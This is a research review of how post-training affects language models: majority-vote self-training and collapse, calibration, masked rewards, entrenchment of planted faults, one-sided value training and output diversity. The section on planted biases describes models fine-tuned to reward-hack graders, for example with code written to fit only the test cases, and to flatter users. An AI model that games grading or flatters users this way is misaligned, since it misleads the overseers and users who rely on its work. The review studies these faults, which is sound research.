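One experiment compared different ways of preparing a Llama base model before reinforcement learning with its own majority-vote answers as labels. The model improved if it had first been fine-tuned on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning, but not if it had been fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions. Pretraining on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics increased the benefit of fine-tuning on full reasoning but could not replace that fine-tuning.

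The comparison shows that preparation matters, but it doesn't establish that faithfulness is the reason. A model trained on a billion tokens of correct reasoning probably also gets more problems right, so its majority labels are more accurate.

### Why wrong labels can give the right update

Wilson and colleagues argue that analyzing one problem at a time, as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and others do, misses how problems affect one another during training. A training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In their measurements on three models, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem once a batch had 64 problems. Whether the model improves on a problem therefore depends mostly on the labels of the other problems.

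A gradient is the direction in which a problem would change the weights. Let G be the total gradient with true labels, and suppose a fraction ε of the B problems in a batch have wrong majority labels. Each wrong label adds an error to the total. The part of the summed errors that points away from G has a size, relative to G, of R, where

R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · [ 1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e ] / [ 1 + (B − 1)ρ_g ].

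Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one problem's error and of its true-label gradient. ρ_e measures how far the errors of different problems point the same way, and ρ_g measures this for their true-label gradients. If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and the errors largely cancel as the batch grows, while the true-label gradients keep adding up.

For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the true-label gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for one model. The formula then gives these values for R:

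| Problems per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors that share a direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62 percent | 66 percent |
| 256 | 29 percent | 54 percent |
| 4,096 | 8 percent | 50 percent |

A large enough batch gives nearly the right update even though half the labels are wrong, as long as the errors are unrelated. If the errors are related, R stays at or above 50 percent however large the batch is.

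At the start of training, the measured errors of Qwen3-4B-Base on different problems were about as unrelated to one another as those of a purely random reward, while the true-label gradients clearly shared a direction. Wilson and colleagues then compared the majority-label and true-label updates for five models from the Qwen and Llama families. Any two updates differ somewhat because they come from different problems, so they corrected for this before computing the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way. The estimates ranged from 1.00 to 1.01. The least certain, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had a 95 percent interval from 0.92 to 1.07.

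They also corrupted true labels on purpose. Reversing 20 percent of the rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. But when they reversed the same share by taking the reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the update and the correct direction fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31 percent this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The number of wrong rewards therefore matters much less than whether the errors follow a pattern.

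Training with majority labels also corrected some wrong majority answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from drawing new samples alone. It became wrong on 3 of the 68 problems where it had been right.

True labels were still better. On all of MATH-500, majority labels raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while true labels raised it to 84.5 percent. The gains in single-sample accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with true labels. So even in this favorable case, training on majority labels mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting.

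The comparison of updates also leaves out 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, because every response to them earned the same true reward. The reported accuracies imply that the model got nearly all of these problems wrong every time. True labels give no training signal on them, but majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. With these problems included, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but the misdirected part of the update grew from 43 to 75 percent of the true-label update.

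### Whether these conditions held where training collapsed

The argument requires large batches, labels from the current model and errors that stay unrelated. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when many problems share a misconception or when training returns to the same problems until their errors add up. Their own training runs were short compared with those that collapsed:

| Training run | Problems per step | Steps | Passes through the data |
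|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, whole run | 256 | 26 | 0.2 |
| Shafayat and colleagues on DAPO, until accuracy peaked | 16 | 400–600 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues on science, until collapse | 64 | about 500 | 31 |

Repeated problems may have contributed to the collapse on science, where the model had seen each problem about 31 times. Repetition cannot explain the decline on DAPO, which began before the model had finished its first pass through the data. Batch size may have contributed to that decline. In the three models for which Wilson and colleagues measured this, the direction shared by the true-label gradients outweighs the parts specific to each problem only in batches of more than 37 to 66 problems, and the DAPO run used batches of 16. But unrelated errors in small batches should also cancel over many steps, so small batches alone would not make a model give the same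 answer to everything.

By the time a model answers 0 to every problem, the errors share a direction, since every wrong label rewards the same answer. Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse, so there is no measurement of how the errors became related. They did find a small common component over nine steps. The errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true-label gradients, and the sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated. The entropy of the model trained on majority labels rose sharply after step 15, but they did not analyze this. The rise could be an early sign of the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw, or it could be harmless.

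The two bodies of evidence are compatible because majority labels can produce nearly the right update for dozens of steps, while the same reward can still ruin a model after hundreds. The favorable training runs also used only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### What happens to confidence

A model can keep its accuracy while becoming worse at indicating when it is right. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied this in a simpler kind of self-training, without votes or rewards. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions once each and was trained on its own answers. After each round, the researchers tested it on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

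The researchers separated two properties of the model's confidence. One is its overall level, which a developer can correct afterward by changing the temperature applied to the model's scores. To measure it, they chose a temperature at which the original model's average confidence matched its accuracy, then recorded how far the two diverged. Without this step, almost any change that made the model less confident would have looked like an improvement, because the original model was 96 percent confident on average but only 57 percent accurate.

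The other property is discrimination, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. They measured it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changing the temperature generally cannot fix a poor score.

After five rounds, accuracy had barely changed, at 56.7 percent, and AUROC had gone from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within the noise. But average confidence was now 4.9 points above accuracy. Accuracy also fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, and users are least likely to check those answers.

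The experiment also supports the derivation that copying unselected samples does not by itself sharpen a model. The usual procedure differs from such copying because it trains on each answer twice and uses top-p sampling, which drops the least likely words at each step. Together these differences cut the entropy of the model's answers by 60 percent over four rounds. With one pass over the answers and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, although the researchers ran this version only once.

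Several remedies designed to prevent collapse overcorrected:

| Training method | AUROC | Average confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-training | 0.704 | +4.9 |
| Bonus for entropy | 0.715 | 0.0 |
| One pass over each answer | 0.727 | −1.7 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −6.9 |
| Focal loss, which gives less weight to confident predictions | 0.742 | −13.2 |
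| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 0.720 | −19.0 |

The entropy bonus and the single pass kept the model's confidence at about the right level but did not clearly improve discrimination. The focal loss and the second sample improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. Replacing half the answers with correct ones, a standard defense against model collapse, made the model the most underconfident.

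This kind of underconfidence is easy to fix. Without using labels, Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature that returned the model's average entropy to that of the calibrated original. For the focal loss, this reduced the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 when they fitted the temperature with labels. The advantage in discrimination remained.

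These results may understate the effect of majority-vote training, which also selects among the answers. The closest test kept only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. The model's confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when the test kept a random half, though this was again a single run. Changing the temperature also cannot restore a model that answers 0 to everything, because it never changes which answer is most likely. The comparison also rests on one small model, three runs per method and differences in AUROC of a few hundredths.

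### Keeping the reward away from the answer

Most proposed fixes change how training chooses the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything about the answers except which one was most common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the only one of the three that uses evidence from outside the model. It has tools check the answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

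*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes which words the reward can affect. Ordinary training makes every word of a rewarded response more likely, both in the reasoning and in the final answer that follows it. The model can therefore get more reward by learning to write a popular answer regardless of its reasoning, as Qwen2.5-3B did with the answer 0. Ye and colleagues found that, under majority voting, the probabilities of the answer words moved away from the original model's much faster than those of the reasoning words.

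Outcome-masked GRPO still computes the reward from the answers but blocks its effect on the answer words, so training can raise the reward only by changing the reasoning. The method also rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency rather than all or nothing. To get more votes with little extra compute, it gives the model pairs of its own solutions and asks for a short answer to the original problem. Eight responses yield 56 such answers, which together with the original eight make 64 votes.

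They trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH and extended the training to ten passes. With majority voting, accuracy ended near zero, while the masked version stayed close to training with true labels. Accuracy collapsed again when they removed the mask. Training was also stable with a partial mask that let through a quarter of the reward's effect on the answer, but accuracy declined slowly when half got through and collapsed quickly at three-quarters. KL divergence would not have been a reliable warning, since it stayed low when majority voting collapsed here but jumped in Shafayat and colleagues' runs.

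On nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge, the average scores were:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Masked | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

For methods that collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues used the version that had scored best on labeled validation problems, so majority voting's final collapse does not explain why it scored lower. The improvement on the Llama model is small, and masking was not the only reason for the gains.

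Masking also preserved more of the models' variety when Ye and colleagues trained them directly on the unlabeled test problems. They report a single average that mixes the accuracy of one response with pass@k for 4 to 16 responses. Separating the two, and averaging each over the five mathematics benchmarks, gives a clearer result:

| Model and measure | Before training | Majority vote | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
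| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one response | 27.3 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, pass@k | 49.6 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one response | 27.6 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@k | 46.3 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one response | 29.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pass@k | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 |

Majority voting made single responses more accurate but lowered pass@k in all three models. The fall in the Llama model's mixed average comes entirely from pass@k, although Ye and colleagues interpret it as convergence on wrong answers. Masking recovered most of the lost pass@k for the Llama model and more than half for Qwen2.5-7B. Only Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended above its untrained score.

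The mask blocks one shortcut but leaves the label unchanged, so if faulty reasoning leads most responses to the same wrong answer, the method still rewards that reasoning. The main tests also used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues tried plain majority voting on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, which did not collapse right away but declined late in training.

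## Experiments on models with a planted bias

Some researchers fine-tune a model until it has a known fault or preference, train it further, and measure whether this planted bias becomes stronger or harder to override. They do this because tendencies such as flattering users or favoring one set of values can't be checked against an answer key, as a model's most common answer to a mathematics problem can. Outsiders also rarely know which part of a released model's training produced such a tendency.

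Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted faults in 108 models and then trained those models for consistency. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave each copy one of four faults:

| Fault | Training that planted it | Average rate afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems in which a user gives a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirms it | Agrees with 77.6 percent of wrong answers |
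| Reward hacking | Examples of gaming a grading method, such as code written to fit only the test cases | 76.1 percent |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice, which also leads to harmful answers on other topics | 18.0 percent |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance goes with praise | Follows the false pattern in 40.3 percent of counterexamples |

They applied seven consistency methods to these models, for 602 runs in all. In five of the methods, the model writes new answers to held-out prompts and then trains on them. The other two are ACT and BCT, which train a model to treat a prompt with a distracting cue like the plain version. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, and the number of runs in which the fault became less common:

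| Planted fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (20 of 20) | −48.5 (19 of 20) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (19 of 20) | −17.5 (19 of 20) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (6 of 20) | −13.2 (14 of 20) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2 of 20) | +10.0 (7 of 20) |

Consistency training removed most of the reward hacking but increased sycophancy, which ACT and BCT were designed partly to prevent. The increase with BCT is uncertain, since a split of 7 to 13 could easily be due to chance.

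The training may also have damaged the models. Africa and Mani report average MMLU scores of 28.2 percent after ACT and 25.7 percent after BCT, compared with about 52 percent after the other five methods. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Their breakdown by base model doesn't match these averages, so the size of the loss is unclear. Such damage could affect the results, because a model that can no longer do a task has fewer ways to cheat at it, and a model that can no longer compute a greatest common divisor is less able to correct a user's wrong answer.

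### Stable and brittle behavior

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training reinforces behavior that stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes, and suppresses behavior that varies. Suppose, for example, that training keeps an answer only if two independent samples match. A model that gives the same flattering reply 78 percent of the time and the correct reply 22 percent of the time will give two flattering replies in 61 percent of pairs and two correct ones in 5 percent. Flattery then makes up 93 percent of the answers that training keeps, up from 78 percent.

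Suppose a model cheats 76 percent of the time but divides its cheating evenly among five tricks. Both answers in a pair use the same trick 12 percent of the time and both give the honest answer 6 percent of the time, so cheating falls to 67 percent of the answers kept.

The planted faults seem to differ in this way. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers took many forms. Africa and Mani also compared 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models' answers to the same prompts. The distributions of answers were about ten times further apart for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measures how much two models differ, not how much one model's behavior changes with the prompt.

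Results from the largest models are harder to interpret. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the five methods that write new answers raised reward hacking by 23.0 points on average, and reward hacking did not decrease in any of the ten runs. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit grading more coherently, which would make the behavior stable. That is possible, but they did not measure how stable the behavior was before training, so the explanation could have fit a decrease equally well. Each large model also had only one run per method and fault.

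### Controls that complicate the explanation

Some consistency methods choose among several candidate answers, and Africa and Mani derived when this choice should make a fault worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If training keeps the highest-scoring of k answers, the probability that the kept answer shows the fault is

E[ η( max(s₁, …, s_k) ) ].

The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selecting the highest-scoring answer amplifies the fault if η rises with the score and suppresses it if η falls. Suppose 60 percent of answers with above-median scores are sycophantic, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The highest-scoring of three answers is above the median seven times in eight, so keeping it raises sycophancy from 50 to 57.5 percent. If both halves are equally sycophantic, selection has no effect on sycophancy.

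In practice η was mostly flat, varying by less than 10 points between low and high scores. Drawing more candidates didn't help either. In Africa and Mani's test of one model with planted reward hacking, the hacking fell by 15 to 22 percent with one candidate and by 7 to 10 percent with 16. Selection by score therefore explains little of the effect.

A further control, greedy self-training, removes selection entirely. The model writes one answer to each prompt, always taking the most probable next word, and then trains on those answers. The table compares this with the five methods that write new answers, for models of up to 20 billion parameters:

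| Method | Source of the training answers | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy self-training | One answer, unselected | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three samples | −2.8 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three, chosen by a separate ranking model | −27.7 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that match across formats | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | +7.8 |
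| Self-rewarding | One answer with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | +6.0 |

Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking more than three of the consistency methods did, without raising sycophancy. Africa and Mani conclude that retraining on a model's own output suppresses brittle faults, while scoring, selection and refinement increase sycophancy.

The evidence for the second part is weak. Self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy the most, but neither involved selecting among candidates in these runs. Sycophancy fell slightly with diverse decoding, which did involve selection. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from greedy self-training on sycophancy (p = 0.04), and that test was not corrected for the number of methods compared.

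The increase in sycophancy also came mostly from one model. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average increase for all five smaller models was about 4 points, so the other three changed by less than a point on average. Reward hacking, by contrast, fell by about 15 points in both versions of Llama. Africa and Mani infer that RLHF protects against the increase in sycophancy, but caution that developers often fine-tune base models before any RLHF.

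Across all methods and model sizes, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs. Africa and Mani treat these runs as independent and report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. But up to seven runs started from the same planted model, so the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Why earlier studies found less sycophancy

Earlier experiments with the same methods had the opposite result. Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT each made ordinary Gemma models more resistant to users' wrong suggestions. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which introduced BCT, found that training against one kind of bias also reduced eight other kinds not used in training.

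Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the model behaves before consistency training. An ordinary model usually answers well when the prompt contains no cue, so training it to give the same answer when the cue is present improves its behavior. A model with a planted bias may already misbehave without the cue, in which case the same training teaches it to misbehave with the cue too. Irpan and colleagues had warned that their methods could make such a model consistently unsafe.

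This principle is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the sycophancy result. In Africa and Mani's example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The cued prompt proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. Copying a correct calculation from the first prompt to the second should make the model less sycophantic.

The way Africa and Mani paired their prompts may have contributed to their results. Irpan and colleagues' paired prompts differed only in the added cue. Africa and Mani's example prompts share almost no wording, so matching the model's internal activations on them could disrupt its computation rather than teach it to ignore an opinion. The low MMLU scores are consistent with such damage.

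The model's behavior before ACT and BCT may better explain the fall in emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani planted this fault using questions that included a sentence expressing the user's willingness to take large risks. ACT and BCT then used the model's behavior on questions without that sentence as the target. If the planted fault was weaker on those questions, the training would have spread the better behavior to questions with the sentence.

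### Training toward one side of a value

Consistency training starts from a bias the model already has, but training on one-sided examples or preferences can create one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favor one side of six cultural contrasts, including individualism against collectivism and planning against tolerance of uncertainty. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

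They used 1,417 questions for training and 1,536 for testing. The test questions included every question about work and family, so the researchers could see whether a lean spread to new topics. For each contrast, they trained one copy of a model toward each side and measured three things:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained side when the prompt asks for no particular perspective.
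- Steerability is the share on which it picks the individualist answer when told to follow individualist principles and the collectivist answer when told to follow collectivist ones, and likewise for the other contrasts.
- Recognition is the share on which it correctly identifies which answer expresses each side, without having to endorse either.

A model that always picks the trained side scores zero on steerability and recognition, and random choice scores about 25 percent. The table shows the results, in percent, for Llama-3.1 before training, after supervised fine-tuning toward one side, and after a later repair:

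| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Steerability | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognition | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The default starts at 50 percent because each contrast has one run in each direction. Dierking and colleagues call the default's shift toward the trained side "default collapse". The collapse carried over to the new topics, where the trained models picked the trained side on 99 percent of questions and were steerable on about 1 percent. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern.

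The default changed faster than steerability. It moved almost completely within a small part of the first pass through the data, while steerability continued to fall. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80 percent with β = 2 and ended below 25 percent with β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so their values are 0.5 and 20.) A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still take the other side when asked.

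With RLHF on Llama-3.1, the model's default also depended on the penalty. The model picked the trained side on 52 percent of questions at β = 0.2 and on 90 percent at β = 0.02. Steerability declined during training at every β, and it declined faster when the penalty was weaker.

Dierking and colleagues also tested what happens when raters disagree. At β = 0.001, preferences split 75 to 25 moved the default to 93 percent, about as far as unanimous preferences did. A 55 to 45 split moved it to 70 percent. The formula for the RLHF optimum predicts this amplification, but the 70 percent figure also reflects errors in the reward models trained on the 55 to 45 split, which preferred the majority's side on only about two-thirds of the test questions. The trained model may therefore have followed the reward model closely on each question, even though its overall default looks more moderate.

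### Failure to recognize the other side

A model might fail to take the other side because it cannot tell which answer expresses that side, or because it can tell but doesn't follow the instruction. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, so Dierking and colleagues conclude that the first kind of failure is much more common.

However, recognition fell to 11 percent, which is below chance. The model often picked the trained side no matter which side the question described. It may still have had the knowledge needed to tell the answers apart but no longer used it when choosing between two options.

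The models' free-text answers support this interpretation. GPT-5.6-Luna rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side. After 1,314 training steps, Llama-3.1 was steerable on only 0.7 percent of multiple-choice questions. But when Dierking and colleagues asked it to argue the untrained side in free text, its answers averaged 4.89, down from 6.28 before training. The model had become worse at arguing for that side but still leaned toward it when asked.

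The link between training pressure and steerability is also less clear in free-text answers. After RLHF, the models trained with the weakest penalty (β = 0.001) had an average score of 5.38 over both sides, compared with 4.31 at β = 0.1. They were therefore not the least steerable, which is the reverse of what the multiple-choice results suggest.

A second experiment used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Training toward one group lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the fall in steerability in this experiment.

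The repair nevertheless worked in both experiments. Dierking and colleagues took the Llama models with collapsed defaults and trained them only to identify which answer matched a stated principle, using both sides of every training question. Steerability returned to 95 percent on the cultural questions and rose to 66 percent on the political survey questions, well above where it had started. The default stayed at 90 percent in both cases. Free-text steerability on the cultural questions also recovered, to 6.63 out of 7.

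The success of the repair doesn't establish that lost recognition caused the problem. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so the skill may have carried over directly from one task to the other. Recognition training also rewards opposite answers to the same question depending on the principle in the prompt, which the one-sided training never did. The model may have relearned to make its choice depend on that principle, which is a form of equivariance.

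The repair also had side effects. In one of the twelve runs, the default on the trained side fell to 35 percent. On average, 13 percent of the free-text answers were invalid afterward, and in one run 79 percent were.

The multiple-choice scores have another weakness. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama on full-sentence answers but tested it by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. After one-sided fine-tuning, three of the twelve models gave these letters almost no probability, so the test compared two very unlikely outputs. The main result doesn't depend on those three models, because steerability was at most 0.9 percent in each of the six models that gave the letters at least 80 percent of the probability. The RLHF results are less secure, because the letters received an average of between 13 and 41 percent of the probability at every β.

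### What the two studies have in common

The studies test different causes. Africa and Mani first plant a fault and then apply consistency losses, which take their targets from the model's own behavior. Dierking and colleagues train with a signal that comes from outside the model and always favors the same side, and they use no consistency loss. The same training therefore creates the bias and makes it harder to override.

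The two studies also measure different faults. Africa and Mani found that training for consistency can make a model more sycophantic, which is a form of drift because the model is more easily swayed by a user's opinion. They did not test whether an instruction could override the planted faults. Dierking and colleagues did, and found rigidity, but they told the model which side to take without giving it evidence for that side. The loss of steerability therefore doesn't show that the model would be slow to change a factual belief.

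In both studies, the outcome depended on whether the training examples included the behavior the researchers wanted to keep. Irpan and colleagues' models had good answers to copy. Recognition training gave Dierking and colleagues' models examples from both sides, while one-sided training included no examples in which the prompt called for the other answer. Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the objective with a method called stance-distribution matching, which controls how often each side appears by default.

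### Limits for deployed models

Planting a bias lets researchers identify a cause, but a planted bias may behave differently from one that arises in ordinary training. Africa and Mani used about 20 arithmetic problems to make their models sycophantic. Sycophancy learned from many kinds of conversation could be more stable or more dependent on context. Africa and Mani acknowledge that their artificial faults may be poor proxies for natural ones.

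Post-training of a deployed model also usually rewards following instructions as well as particular opinions, and some of those instructions ask for a perspective that the model does not take by default. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided runs did not reward taking such perspectives, so the fall in steerability from 88 to 0.9 percent shows the effect of one-sided training alone. A small number of recognition examples reversed most of the loss, which suggests that ordinary instruction data could prevent much of it. Their experiments did not test mixing in such data, and each setting had only one training run.

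These experiments also can't establish how common the problem is. A developer may not know which values a preference dataset favors, or whether its different aims reinforce or offset one another. To find out, the developer has to test the finished model with both neutral prompts and explicit requests for other perspectives, because a model that is one-sided by default may still be able to take the other side.

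## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

Post-training for a chat model usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training, and often reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some developers publish a copy of the model from each stage, so researchers can compare the variety of its answers before and after without adding anything to the model themselves. The results depend partly on which kind of variety they measure.

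### Measures of diversity

The simplest measures are based on wording. One is the number of distinct phrases of one to five words in a set of answers, divided by the number expected by chance. Another, Self-BLEU, measures how much wording each answer shares with the others.

Embedding measures look at meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The spread of n answers is the average distance over all pairs:

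spread = average of [ 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ],

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. The same calculation on answers from two different models measures how alike the models are. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy or irrelevant text also raises the spread, so answers should meet a basic standard of quality first.

A third approach counts answers that differ in a way users would care about. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. They trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labeled pairs to make this judgment, and it agreed with the human label on 79 of 100 further pairs.

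Measures of diversity can move in opposite directions on the same outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared short stories from a base model and its post-trained version. The distinct-phrase score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The post-trained model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. Base models often repeat phrases within a single text, which may explain the base model's low distinct-phrase score.

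Even two measures of wording can disagree. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, sampled five explanations for each answer to a commonsense test. Explanations from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B had a higher share of distinct two-word phrases than those from the base version (0.750 against 0.719), but the five explanations also had more wording in common (one minus Self-BLEU was lower, at 0.745 against 0.833). The disagreement remained when the researchers compared only explanations of equal length for the same chosen answer.

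### Early reports, 2022 to 2024

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI company Conjecture, drew attention to repeated answers by comparing OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version that follows instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no single answer, and it often gave the next word a probability above 99 percent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly.

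*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, but a later correction says that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and that it collapsed more than a model trained with RLHF. This result is not surprising, because selecting among samples sharpens a model even without reinforcement learning.

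Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and follow instructions, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Answers to the same prompt varied substantially less after RLHF than after SFT, but RLHF generalized better to unfamiliar inputs. For summarization they set β to 0.05, low enough that, in the ideal case, a small difference in reward would make the model choose the higher-reward answer almost every time.

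They also pooled one answer from each prompt and found that the model had become more uniform across prompts, but to a lesser extent and only on some measures. They interpreted this as a common style that appears whatever the input, which is much milder than giving the same answer to everything.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) tried to identify which training stages cause the loss of diversity. It separated diversity in next-word predictions from diversity in whole outputs and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Other researchers attributed the loss in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT, but their models differed in training data as well as method.

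### Diversity by training stage

Karouzos and colleagues had better material for separating data from method. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, published copies from every stage of three lines of training that began with the same base model:

- Think learned to reason before answering. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
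- Instruct went through the same three stages but answers directly. Its SFT drew on a broader mix of sources.
- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The table shows the average change in embedding spread at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's spread:

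| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The full Think and Instruct recipes ended with almost the same level of diversity. DPO reduced diversity only slightly in Think, probably because little was left after SFT, but it removed much of what remained in Instruct.

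Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, since two teachers supply a narrower range of answers than many sources do. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's SFT raised diversity from 38 to 62 percent of the base level. SFT therefore lowered diversity in Think and raised it in Instruct, which is good evidence that the method alone doesn't determine the outcome. But Instruct's diversity had already collapsed before its SFT began, and its answer format changed along with its data.

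RL-Zero was highly diverse but performed much worse than Think. Its variants solved 50 to 61 percent of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K in one attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero may have kept its variety largely because training changed its behavior so little.

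Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning format was narrowing the answers by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on the six tasks with checkable answers, but diversity hardly changed. The largest recovery they mention was in stories, where the spread rose by 0.046 after a total loss of 0.34. The narrowing therefore comes mostly from what the model has learned, not from reasoning first. However, they compared only the final answers, and the reasoning itself may vary more.

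### How much to blame preference training

These results weaken the common view that preference training is the main cause of lost diversity, because almost all of Think's loss came before any preference training. Preference training may still contribute, since DPO removed 23 points of Instruct's diversity and Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after SFT. One possible reason is that raters prefer familiar text.

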